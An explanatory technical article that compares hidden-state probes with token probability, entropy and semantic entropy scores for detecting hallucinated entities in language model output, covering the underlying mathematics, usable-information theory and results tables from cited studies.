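# What hidden-state probes add beyond token probabilities and entropy in detecting hallucinations

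## Token scores, hidden-state probes and how they are compared

In the study of language models, a hallucination is generated content that is fluent but false, or that a given source does not support. Familiar examples are invented names, dates and references, such as a journal citation with authors, volume and page numbers for an article that does not exist. The run of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes up one such detail is a fabricated span. The probability of each token gives some evidence about whether a span is fabricated, as does how widely the model spread probability over the alternatives. The model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes those probabilities, may give more. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can turn them into an error score, often a good one. It is harder to establish whether that score contains any information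 that the token probabilities lack.

### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at layer $\ell$ for token position $i$ is a hidden state, written $h_i^{(\ell)}$. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) probes two models of roughly seven billion parameters each. Both have 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

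After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary $V$. The results are the logits, one raw score $z_v$ per candidate token, and the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}.$$

A sampling program then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The logits depend only on the last layer's hidden state at one position. The model computes a token's probability at the position before it, and computes the token's own hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$ only after the token is added to the input.

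### Uncertainty scores

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For a prompt $q$ and a generated token $t_i$ that follows the tokens $t_{<i}$,

$$s_i = -\log p(t_i \mid q, t_{<i}).$$

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.97 has a surprisal of 0.03, and one with probability 0.22 has a surprisal of 1.51. Some papers instead report token-level perplexity, which is $e^{s_i}$, or one divided by the probability. Perplexity ranks tokens in the same order as surprisal, so the two are interchangeable for detection.

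Token entropy describes the whole distribution from which the token came:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid q, t_{<i}) \log p(v \mid q, t_{<i}).$$

Entropy does not depend on which token is sampled. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats in either case, while the surprisal is 0.11 nats for the likely token and 2.30 nats for the unlikely one. Both are single-pass scores, meaning they need only one generation.

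Token scores also fail to separate doubt about the facts from doubt about the wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. The first two mean the same thing, and adding their probabilities together gives a lower entropy over meanings, 0.33.

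That second figure is the semantic entropy. To estimate it, one samples several answers to the same prompt, groups them into clusters of equal meaning and computes

$$H^{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of cluster $c$. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster when each entails the other in the context of the question, and they leave that judgment to a smaller language model. On 300 answers that they labelled by hand, its verdicts were right 92.7% of the time for one question set and 95.5% for another. A simpler, discrete version sets $p(c)$ to the fraction of samples that fall in the cluster, so it needs no token probabilities. The price is computing time. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, put it at five to ten times the cost of a single answer.

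### Probes and the span-max rule

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_i = \sigma\left(w^\top h_i^{(\ell)} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability that token $i$ belongs to a fabricated span. Training fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to examples labelled true or false, and leaves the language model unchanged. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, there are 4,097 values to fit. A LoRA probe also trains small weights added inside the model, called low-rank adapters, so it reads activations that training has altered. Entropy and surprisal need no labels, which complicates many comparisons between them and probes.

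Token scores and hidden-state probes both produce one number per token, but hallucinations are judged over spans. The usual solution is the span-max rule, which gives a span the highest score of any token in it. The rule uses the maximum because most of a false span may be correct. In "born in 2002", an example from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), only the final digits may be wrong.

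Suppose a model fabricates a citation of five tokens, to which it gave probabilities of 0.22, 0.97, 0.99, 0.55 and 0.31. The surprisals are 1.51, 0.03, 0.01, 0.60 and 1.17, and the span's score is the largest of these, 1.51. A true entity can score higher if it could be worded several ways, such as a war with three or four names. Its first token has a probability of only 0.20, because the model divided its probability among the possible openings, and the tokens after it are nearly certain. The first token's surprisal gives the span a score of 1.61, so the true entity looks more suspect than the fabricated citation.

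Averaging might get this pair right. If the true entity is three tokens long and its other two tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, its mean surprisal is 0.55, against 0.66 for the citation. But averaging also dilutes the surprisal of a single wrong token in a long, otherwise predictable span, which is the case the maximum was meant to catch. Neither the mean nor the maximum separates doubt about wording from doubt about fact, because the surprisals don't. A probe could in principle separate them if the hidden state encodes the difference and the training examples are varied enough for the probe to learn it.

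### AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A detector is useful to the extent that it scores errors higher than correct items. The standard measure of this is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

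Suppose a detector scores four fabricated spans at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and ten true ones at 0.85, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. The top fabricated span scores higher than all ten true ones, the next two score higher than nine each, and the last scores higher than seven. The fabricated span therefore scores higher in 35 of the 40 possible pairs of a fabricated and a true span, which gives an AUC of 0.875.

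In practice, a user sets a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate is the share of errors caught when the threshold wrongly flags one in ten correct items. In the example, the threshold can drop to just above 0.50, where it flags one true span (at 0.85) and three of the four fabricated ones, so recall is 75%. A second detector could rank one fabricated span above every true one, another below one true span, and the remaining two below two true spans each. It would also rank five pairs wrongly and so have the same AUC of 0.875, but with one false alarm it would catch only two of the four fabricated spans.

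Neither number depends on how common errors are, but the share of flags that are correct does. In an answer with 90 true entities and ten invented ones, a detector with 70% recall at this setting correctly flags seven invented entities and wrongly flags nine true ones.

### Levels of access

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, distinguishes three levels of access to a model, which determine what information a detector can use. Black-box access provides only text, including repeated samples. Gray-box access adds token probabilities. White-box access, which probes require, adds hidden states and other internal signals. It is usually unavailable for commercial models behind an interface.

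Exact token entropy requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but many gray-box interfaces return only the most probable candidates. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases its detector on the top ten.

Papers use the labels "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-way split, with internal states as white-box and repeated samples as black-box. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) applies "black-box" in its title to a method that works from token entropy. Li and colleagues count semantic entropy as gray-box, whereas Goldshtein and colleagues list it with the black-box methods,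 which fits the discrete version. It is therefore safer to check what a detector takes as input than to rely on its label.

### Early detectors

The oldest of these scores is the likelihood of the whole sequence. Its logarithm is the sum of the token log-probabilities, which researchers often divide by the number of tokens so that long texts do not score worse just because of their length. In machine translation, *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) reported that this log-probability worked better than several methods designed to catch hallucinations. Semantic entropy was introduced in February 2023, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe followed two months later. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on true and false sentences about five topics, such as cities and inventions, and tested it on a sixth, using 6,084 sentences in all. Its average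 accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for the other, on data where guessing gives 50%. *Truth is Universal* (2024) later pointed out that the training sentences were all affirmative, citing evidence that classifiers trained this way fail on negated statements. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which scores a response by its consistency with further samples, left the probe out of its comparisons because full access to internal states was less practical. In 2024 Kossen and colleagues combined semantic entropy with probing. Their semantic entropy probe is a linear probe that predicts, from the hidden state of a single generation, whether the semantic entropy over ten samples would be high or low.

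### Beating a score, adding to it, and what the output lacks

Claims that probes "know more" than token probabilities tend to run three questions together.

One question is whether a probe beats a score when each is used alone. Azaria and Mitchell tested this against a probability baseline that compared how likely a sentence was after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", and judged it true or false according to which was likelier. With the weaker of their two models, the baseline was right 56% of the time on average, against 71% for the best of five probed layers. They also reported raw sentence probabilities for a few examples. The false sentence "Humans don't need water" had a probability several hundred thousand times that of a longer true sentence about water, while the probe scored the false one at 0.03 and the true one at 0.90. These results are good evidence against using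 raw sentence probability to detect false statements. They are weaker evidence that the activations themselves explain the probe's advantage, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled sentences and the probability methods on none, so some of the gap may be due to the labels.

A direct comparison between a probe and a score does not show whether the probe adds to the score. A probe with an AUC of 0.80 may raise an entropy detector's AUC from 0.85 to 0.90 if the two fail on different items, while a probe at 0.90 may not improve a good output-side detector at all. The relevant measure is the conditional gain, which is the rise in AUC when hidden states are added to a detector that already uses output-side information (the prompt, the text, the token scores and any repeated samples). Azaria and Mitchell did not measure it. They proposed adding word probabilities to their classifier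 in later work, and noted that these might be redundant. That experiment would measure what scores add to activations rather than the conditional gain from hidden states.

A positive conditional gain does not establish the most ambitious claim for probes, that the information is absent from the output, because the baseline may have discarded information the output contains. Goldshtein and colleagues give the example of a model that splits its probability between "big" and "small", which can produce exactly the same probabilities as one that splits it between "big" and "huge". Only the first pair is a conflict about the facts, and no function of the probabilities alone can distinguish the two cases. A probe might distinguish them and so add to entropy, but the candidate tokens provide the same information without access to the hidden states. Semantic entropy probes raise a similar doubt. They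 are trained to predict a quantity computed from outputs, which ten further samples would reveal. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, they took less computing time than the sampling methods they imitate but did not match their performance.

Output-side detectors can also use the generated text itself, and their accuracy depends on which model evaluates it. Azaria and Mitchell had one of their models generate 245 factual statements, about half of them true. The best probe labelled about 71% correctly, after they had tuned its threshold on part of the set. The same type of classifier, trained on sentence vectors from BERT, a smaller language model, labelled 57% correctly. GPT-4, given only the sentences, reached 84%. Even if an experiment shows that particular output-side detectors miss what a probe finds, another such detector might still find it.

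## What a hidden state can hold that a token score cannot

The model computes a token's entropy and surprisal from a hidden state of several thousand numbers, so the state must contain far more information than either score. But under mild conditions, one can recover almost all of the last layer's state from the complete list of token probabilities. So if a probe beats entropy, the output may still contain the information the probe uses.

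### From probabilities back to the hidden state

Let $x$ be the last layer's hidden state at one position, a list of $d$ numbers. The model normalises $x$ before turning it into logits. Layer normalisation, as in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the $d$ numbers and divides by their standard deviation, while Llama models only rescale. Call the result $h$. Leaving aside some known constants, the logits are

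$$z = Uh,$$

where $U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each vocabulary token and $d$ columns. In GPT-2 Small, 768 numbers produce 50,257 logits. Anyone with the logits and the matrix therefore has 50,257 linear equations in 768 unknowns. If the columns of $U$ are linearly independent (the matrix has full column rank), the equations have exactly one solution:

$$h = (U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top z.$$

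The softmax loses a little, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparing each token with a reference token $r$ cancels the unknown constant:

$$\log p(v) - \log p(r) = (U_v - U_r)\cdot h,$$

where $U_v$ is the row for token $v$. Each difference is a known weighted sum of the entries of $h$. A change in $h$ leaves all these differences alone only if it raises every logit by the same amount. At most one direction has this property. If there were two, some combination of them would leave every logit unchanged, which full column rank rules out. Normalisation narrows down even that direction. It places the states on the surface of a sphere, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes, and a straight line meets a sphere in at most two points.

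A toy model shows how the state can be recovered from token probabilities. It has $d = 2$ and four tokens, whose rows in $U$ are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The state (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1, 3 and −2, and log-probabilities of −1.41, −2.41, −0.41 and −5.41. The first and fourth log-probabilities differ by $2h_1 = 4$, so $h_1 = 2$. The second and fourth differ by $h_1 + h_2 = 3$, so $h_2 = 1$. Three of the four probabilities are therefore enough to recover the state. The entropy of this distribution is 0.86, but a whole curve of states has that same entropy, so entropy alone cannot identify the state.

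Real models seem to meet the rank condition, at least approximately. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected output distributions for many prompts and measured how many independent directions the distributions spanned. For models of known size, this number equaled the size of the hidden state. They used the same method to estimate that the hidden states of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo have about 4,096 entries.

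*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), by Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, showed that $d + 1$ log-probabilities suffice to recover the state up to a linear map, even without access to $U$. The chosen tokens' rows of $U$ must be sufficiently independent, so in practice the researchers used about a hundred extra tokens. They tested the compressed distributions by training a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from them. With one generation step from Llama 2, it recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly, against 26.6% for an earlier method that used every token's log-probability, so compression caused no measurable loss in prompt recovery.

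A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, which is also a weighted sum of the logits. A classifier trained on the complete log-probabilities could therefore reproduce a last-layer linear probe without reading any activations, apart from the one doubtful direction. This holds only for the normalised last-layer state at the position where the model computed those probabilities.

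### What the last layer does not pass on

Normalisation removes the length of $x$, so doubling every entry of $x$ gives the same $h$ and the same probabilities. Layer normalisation also removes the mean of the entries. A probe that reads $x$ directly can use both the length and the mean, but they are only two numbers out of thousands.

The recovery also becomes unreliable in directions that $U$ shrinks to almost nothing. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. In a direction with a factor of 0.001, a rounding error of 0.01 in the logits becomes an error of 10 in the recovered state. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 Small's singular values drop sharply towards zero around the 755th of 768. So roughly a dozen directions have almost no direct effect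 on the logits.

The model still uses these directions. A few units in the final layer, called entropy neurons, write almost exclusively to them, with unusually large weights. A large value in a near-null direction makes $x$ longer, so the division in the normalisation step shrinks all its other components, which also shrinks the gaps between logits.

Suppose that the part of a state that directly affects the logits has length 3, and that the top two tokens are 4 logits apart. Counting only those two, the top token has a probability of 0.98 and the entropy is 0.09. If an entropy neuron adds 4 in a near-null direction, the length of the state rises from 3 to 5. Normalisation then shrinks the part that affects the logits to three fifths of its size. The gap falls to 2.4 logits and the top probability to 0.92, while the entropy rises to 0.29. The order of the tokens stays the same.

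The near-null directions therefore do affect the output, by flattening the distribution. To measure how much of the neurons' effect depends on the normalisation scale, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and compared the change in the model's prediction loss when the scale could respond with the change when it was held constant. For entropy neurons, about 80% of the effect depended on the scale in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. One neuron in GPT-2 Small had an especially large effect on repeated text, where limiting its activation cut the entropy by up to 70%. The researchers interpret this neuron as a hedge because it slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident wrong ones.

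A hedging signal could help detect errors. Entropy combines it with every other cause of a flat distribution, including harmless choices of wording, and a probe on the neuron itself might separate them. This is still a conjecture, because Stolfo and colleagues measured next-token prediction, not the truth of statements. *HARP* (2025) builds a hallucination detector on a related idea. It splits hidden states into a part that the unembedding passes on and a part that it filters out, defined as the directions with a singular value of zero. A matrix of full column rank has no such directions, so any practical version has to treat singular values below some cut-off as zero. Even if such a detector worked, the output might still carry the signal, because the total size of the filtered part affects how flat the distribution is. To show that the output lacks the signal, the detector would have to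 outperform one that uses the complete distribution.

### Four other reasons for a gap

The hidden state's length, its mean and a few directions that barely affect the token scores are a narrow basis for a large advantage for probes, though such an advantage is mathematically possible. Probes also differ from token scores in ways unrelated to the information lost in the last layer.

The most obvious is that a score reduces the whole distribution to one number. Suppose a model is writing about a company and splits its probability evenly between "U.S." and "American". A few words later it splits evenly between "1947" and "1952" for the founding year. The entropy is the same in both places:

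$$-(0.5\log 0.5 + 0.5\log 0.5) = 0.693.$$

The surprisal is also 0.693, whichever token the program samples. The company cannot have been founded in both years, so sampling gives a wrong year at least half the time, whereas either adjective is acceptable. A probe could distinguish the two cases from the hidden states, but so could a detector that reads the candidate tokens, as in Goldshtein and colleagues' example of "big" and "small".

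Looking only at the chosen token discards even more information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign one word to a key, insert hundreds of filler tokens, assign another word to a second key, and then ask for the first word. They trained a linear probe on the last-layer state in cases where Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong word. With 256 filler tokens, the probe identified the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. Their conclusion that the information was present but not used is fair for the chosen token, but it does not extend to the full output. Almost everything in a last-layer state is also in the complete probability distribution, so a classifier trained on all the probabilities might have found the right word too.

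A probe can also read layers before the last one. Training adapts the last layer to predicting the next token, so information that does not help with this may fade before reaching it. The algebra above gives no way to recover a middle layer's state from the output. But each layer adds its result to a running sum, so earlier information may still be there and only be harder for a simple classifier to find. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) found that linear probes recover a word's part of speech less well from the later layers of RoBERTa, an older language model. Whether the same happens to signs of a factual error has to be tested separately.

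Entropy and surprisal come from the position before a token, while a probe usually reads the hidden state at the token's own position. Suppose that 1952 is the correct founding year in the example. Entropy and surprisal are 0.693 whether the program samples 1947 or 1952, so neither can distinguish the wrong year from the right one. The hidden state at the year's position depends on which year was sampled, because every layer has processed that year together with the preceding text. The state could therefore reflect a conflict between the year and what the model learned in training.

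The lag matters most for one-token details and for the last token of a span. A wrong token earlier in a span can still affect the scores of the tokens after it. For instance, a wrong first name may make the surname less predictable. The later state also has a counterpart in the output, which is the distribution for the token after the year. A detector using the span-max rule ignores that distribution because the token is outside the span.

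Finally, a probe learns from labelled errors, which entropy does not use. From the labels, it can learn which kinds of statement tend to be false without learning to detect whether a particular statement is false. Suppose a model generates 100 dates, of which 40 are wrong, and 100 country names, of which five are wrong. A classifier that scores every date 1 and every country name 0 flags 89% of the errors and 39% of the correct items. Its AUC is 0.75, counting ties as half, even though it cannot tell a correct date from an incorrect one. Dates are easy to recognise from the hidden state, but they are also easy to recognise from the text.

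### Usable information

None of these four reasons requires extra information in the sense of Shannon's information theory, which measures how far one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For fixed weights, the prompt and the answer determine every hidden state at every layer. Anyone can feed the same text through the model again and obtain the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. Writing $T$ for the text, $S$ for the hidden states and $Y$ for the label (true or false),

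$$I(Y; S \mid T) = 0.$$

Once the text is given, neither hidden states nor token probabilities add any information in Shannon's sense, because the text and the model's weights determine both. Whether a clear factual claim is true depends only on what it states and on the world, so for a fixed set of facts, the text alone determines the label.

One can often recover the text from the states as well. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token passages from GPT-2's last-layer states, with an exact-match rate of 66.9% using a narrow set of candidates and 97.5% using a wider one. Text and states thus hold nearly the same Shannon information, although one is much easier to use for some purposes. Hewitt and colleagues point out that giving every sentence its own arbitrary number would preserve all its Shannon information, but no practical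 classifier could do much with the numbers.

The missing ingredient is a limit on the detector. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues define information relative to a set $\mathcal{F}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average log loss that any of them can reach,

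$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right],$$

where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. The usable information in $X$ is the reduction in this loss compared with having no input:

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X).$$

If half of the spans are fabricated, a predictor with no input has an average log loss of at least 0.693 nats. If the best linear classifier on entropy lowers the loss to 0.55, entropy has 0.143 nats of usable information for linear classifiers. When the set of allowed predictors $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon mutual information.

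Computation can increase usable information but not Shannon information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same Shannon information as its plain text because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. Similarly, a language model's layers may turn the words of a claim into a state from which a linear classifier can predict an error. A more capable detector could do some of that computation itself, as GPT-4 did in Azaria and Mitchell's test.

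To compare a probe with a score, one needs the conditional version. With $B$ as the baseline, such as entropy and surprisal, the usable information that the states add is

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(S \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid B, S).$$

Hewitt and colleagues estimate this by conditional probing. They train one classifier on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together, then subtract the first result from the second. The conditional gain is the same comparison with AUC instead of log loss. Several experiments on hallucination detectors have measured it.

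Hewitt and colleagues illustrate how a direct comparison can mislead with a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. Most words are unambiguous, so this representation would do worse on its own than a simple list of words, even though it supplies exactly what the list lacks. The choice of method changed their finding about RoBERTa's later layers. When they used conditional probing, which supplies the original word vector as a baseline, the part-of-speech information missing from that vector persisted into deeper layers, and only the information already in it faded. In ELMo, an older model, a direct comparison put the advantage over word vectors at 0.20 bits in one layer and 0.16 in the next, while conditional probing put it at 0.22 and 0.20.

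Conditional probing matters particularly for entropy because a linear probe can miss information that entropy captures, even when it reads the last-layer state, which determines the entropy exactly. Calculating entropy from that state involves exponentials and logarithms, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce in general. Giving the probe the entropy as a separate input removes this limitation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can contain a great deal of information about a property in a nonlinear form while a restricted predictor can use little of it.

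How much hidden states add also depends on $\mathcal{F}$, the set of permitted predictors. They may add a lot of information beyond entropy when both detectors are linear, and less when the baseline is a large network that also reads the text. The added usable information cannot be negative in theory, because a classifier can give the states zero weight, but its measured value can be negative when thousands of extra inputs cause a classifier to overfit a small labelled set. Xu and colleagues' error bounds shrink with more data and grow with the complexity of the predictors in $\mathcal{F}$.

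### A comparison from grammar

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a probe and a probability score overlap, using six models with one to nine billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences and made a damaged copy of each by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to separate the originals from the copies, and compared it with the sentence's average log-probability per token.

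The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than log-probability did in three English test sets, and the middle layers generally worked best. The probe trained on English also transferred to other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, it reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, against 0.66 for log-probability. The two scores ranked sentences differently, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.47 on the English sets.

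Wang and colleagues tested whether the hidden states already contained the log-probability. A linear regression on the states at individual tokens explained 55% to 73% of its variance, depending on the model, and one that used only the last token explained 51% to 68%, results they call moderately high. The fact that logits are computed from hidden states does not guarantee this, because a sentence's average log-probability depends on all its past tokens, whereas the last state determines only the distribution for the next one. Adding log-probability to the probe's inputs did not consistently improve performance across models or test sets.

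This last experiment adds the score to the probe, whereas a conditional gain comes from adding the hidden states to the score. The results can still indicate the size of that gain. If the combined detector does about as well as the probe, and the probe does better than the score, then adding the states to the score must help by roughly the probe's lead. But the baseline score is a single average with no training on labels, so the gain could come from any of the four differences.

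The result may not carry over to hallucinations, since an invented date usually appears in a grammatical sentence. When Wang and colleagues also tested pairs of grammatical sentences in which one described a less plausible event, log-probability outperformed the probe. This is not surprising, because the probe was trained on damaged grammar, but it shows how much a probe's advantage depends on its training labels.

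### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One way to find out why a probe beats entropy on fabricated spans is to start with entropy and add the probe's advantages one at a time. Every trained detector should use the same labelled examples and type of classifier, and the test should use spans that none of them saw in training.

| Detector | What a higher AUC than in the row above would suggest |
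|---|---|
| Entropy, without training | Starting point |
| Classifier on entropy, surprisal and the type of entity | Labels help, for example by teaching which types are often wrong |
| The same, plus all log-probabilities at the position before the token | The scores had discarded useful parts of the distribution |
| The same, plus all log-probabilities at the token's own position | The one-token delay matters |
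| The same, plus last-layer states at both positions | The signal is in the length or near-null directions, or is easier to use in this form |
| The same, plus states from earlier layers | Earlier layers hold a signal that the last one lost or obscured |

The second row needs more than entropy because fitting a rising curve to one score would not change the order of the spans or, therefore, the AUC. The third and fourth rows use tens of thousands of inputs per token, which increases the risk of overfitting. The compression that Nazir and colleagues used would reduce these to about as many numbers as the hidden state has, making the comparison between the output-side detector and the probe fairer. A quicker check on timing is to move the probe back by one token and give it the identity of the chosen token as a separate input. If its AUC hardly changes, the delay does not explain the probe's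 advantage.

The derivation supports a prediction only for the fifth row, where the gain should be small if the classifier above it has enough data to use its inputs well. The gain could still be large if a faint direction carries a strong signal. The derivation sets no limit on the gain in the sixth row. A model's middle layers may compute something that distinguishes an invented citation from a real one, or they may process both in the same way, and finding out which requires labelled examples.

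## Head-to-head tests on fabricated entities in long answers

Labeling invented details takes a lot of work because a long answer mixes true details with false ones, sometimes in the same sentence. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues note in *HalluEntity* that most uncertainty methods score whole sentences or paragraphs, so they cannot identify which entity is wrong. In September 2025, Obeso and colleagues compared probes with perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy at the level of single entities. Linear probes outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on long answers. On short answers and mathematics, the margin was smaller, and it disappeared with the smaller of their two main models.

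### Prompts and labels

The prompts come from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for factual detail, and LongFact++, a set about ten times larger that Obeso and colleagues added. Most of LongFact++ consists of questions on 1,000 narrow topics, 20 per topic. The rest are requests for biographies, research summaries with references, or the background of landmark US court cases. Every question ends with a request for as many names, dates, numbers and other specifics as possible, which makes fabrication more likely.

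Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and checked them. It labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the researchers counted both of the last two as hallucinated. An entity had to be right in context, so a real person credited with somebody else's discovery counted as an error. The median labelled span is five tokens long, and nine in ten have at most 13. But when the error is in how real things are related, the span can be a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

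Most of the results are for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The probes for both models were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. About 3,000 were short answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, and the rest were long. The long-answer test used 2,000 prompts kept out of training, half from each collection.

### How the probe learns

The probe reads the layer 95% of the way up the model, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer model. It reads each token's own state, which gives it the one-token advantage over entropy and surprisal described earlier.

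Obeso and colleagues score every entity by the span-max rule, and they also build that rule into training. Let $p_i$ be the probe's output for token $i$, let $y_s$ be 1 for a hallucinated span and 0 for a supported one, and let $y_i$ be the label of the span that contains token $i$, or 0 outside any span. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\Bigl(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\Bigr),$$

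where BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for a label of 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ for a label of 0. Tokens inside a labelled span have a weight $w_i$ of 10 and all others a weight of 1, because ordinary text would otherwise dominate the sum.

If the probe gives the three tokens of a fabricated span 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the unweighted token terms are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11. The first sum therefore pushes the probe to raise its output on all three tokens, including any that are correct. The span term is only 0.11, because one high output is enough. If the same span were true, the span term would be 2.30, and the probe would have to lower its highest output. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts with a signal from every token and ends by optimising the quantity on which the test ranks it.

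Nobody adjusted entropy and surprisal for the maximum in this way. A probe trained on the maximum can learn to give low scores where the choice of wording is harmless, as with the war that has several names.

### What the probe competes with

The perplexity and entropy baselines use the token scores defined earlier and take the maximum over the span. The models wrote their long answers at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At 0.1, the program raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so two candidates at 0.6 and 0.4 end up with odds of about 58 to one. A fabricated name is therefore nearly always the model's most probable choice, and surprisal seldom has an unlikely choice to detect. This may be why perplexity and entropy perform so similarly on long answers.

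Semantic entropy needs repeated samples, and it is not obvious how to get them for one date in the middle of a long text. Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before the entity and had the model continue from that point ten separate times, each for up to twice the entity's length. GPT-4.1 judged which continuations had the same meaning, and their semantic entropy was the entity's score.

This adaptation has two weaknesses. First, the ten continuations can differ when all of them are true and mostly agree when all of them are wrong. If the text breaks off at "Her novels include" and the model names ten different real novels, the semantic entropy is $\log 10 = 2.30$, the maximum for ten samples. If it breaks off before a birthplace, and eight continuations give one wrong city and two give another, the semantic entropy is only 0.50. Second, the score does not depend on which entity the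 answer contains. The procedure clusters only the new continuations, so a correct city and a wrong one after the same words would receive the same score. A stronger version could measure how many of the ten samples agree with the entity in the text.

### Results

The table gives the AUC for each method, with recall at a 10% false-positive rate in brackets. HealthBench is a set of medical prompts, and MATH is a set of mathematics problems. The probes were not trained on either.

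| Test set and model | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 0.760 (36%) | 0.742 (29%) | 0.719 (27%) | 0.854 (59%) | 0.894 (68%) |
| LongFact, 70B | 0.706 (30%) | 0.712 (30%) | 0.714 (39%) | 0.867 (65%) | 0.905 (72%) |
| HealthBench, 8B | 0.651 (20%) | 0.665 (25%) | 0.654 (24%) | 0.856 (58%) | 0.896 (68%) |
| HealthBench, 70B | 0.645 (24%) | 0.647 (24%) | 0.604 (26%) | 0.873 (65%) | 0.906 (71%) |
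| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.902 (75%) | 0.938 (86%) | 0.910 (75%) | 0.918 (76%) | 0.965 (91%) |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.812 (50%) | 0.842 (55%) | 0.810 (55%) | 0.948 (86%) | 0.983 (95%) |
| MATH, 8B | 0.714 (16%) | 0.782 (45%) | 0.852 (58%) | 0.845 (57%) | 0.885 (69%) |
| MATH, 70B | 0.780 (43%) | 0.689 (32%) | 0.793 (40%) | 0.864 (69%) | 0.875 (65%) |

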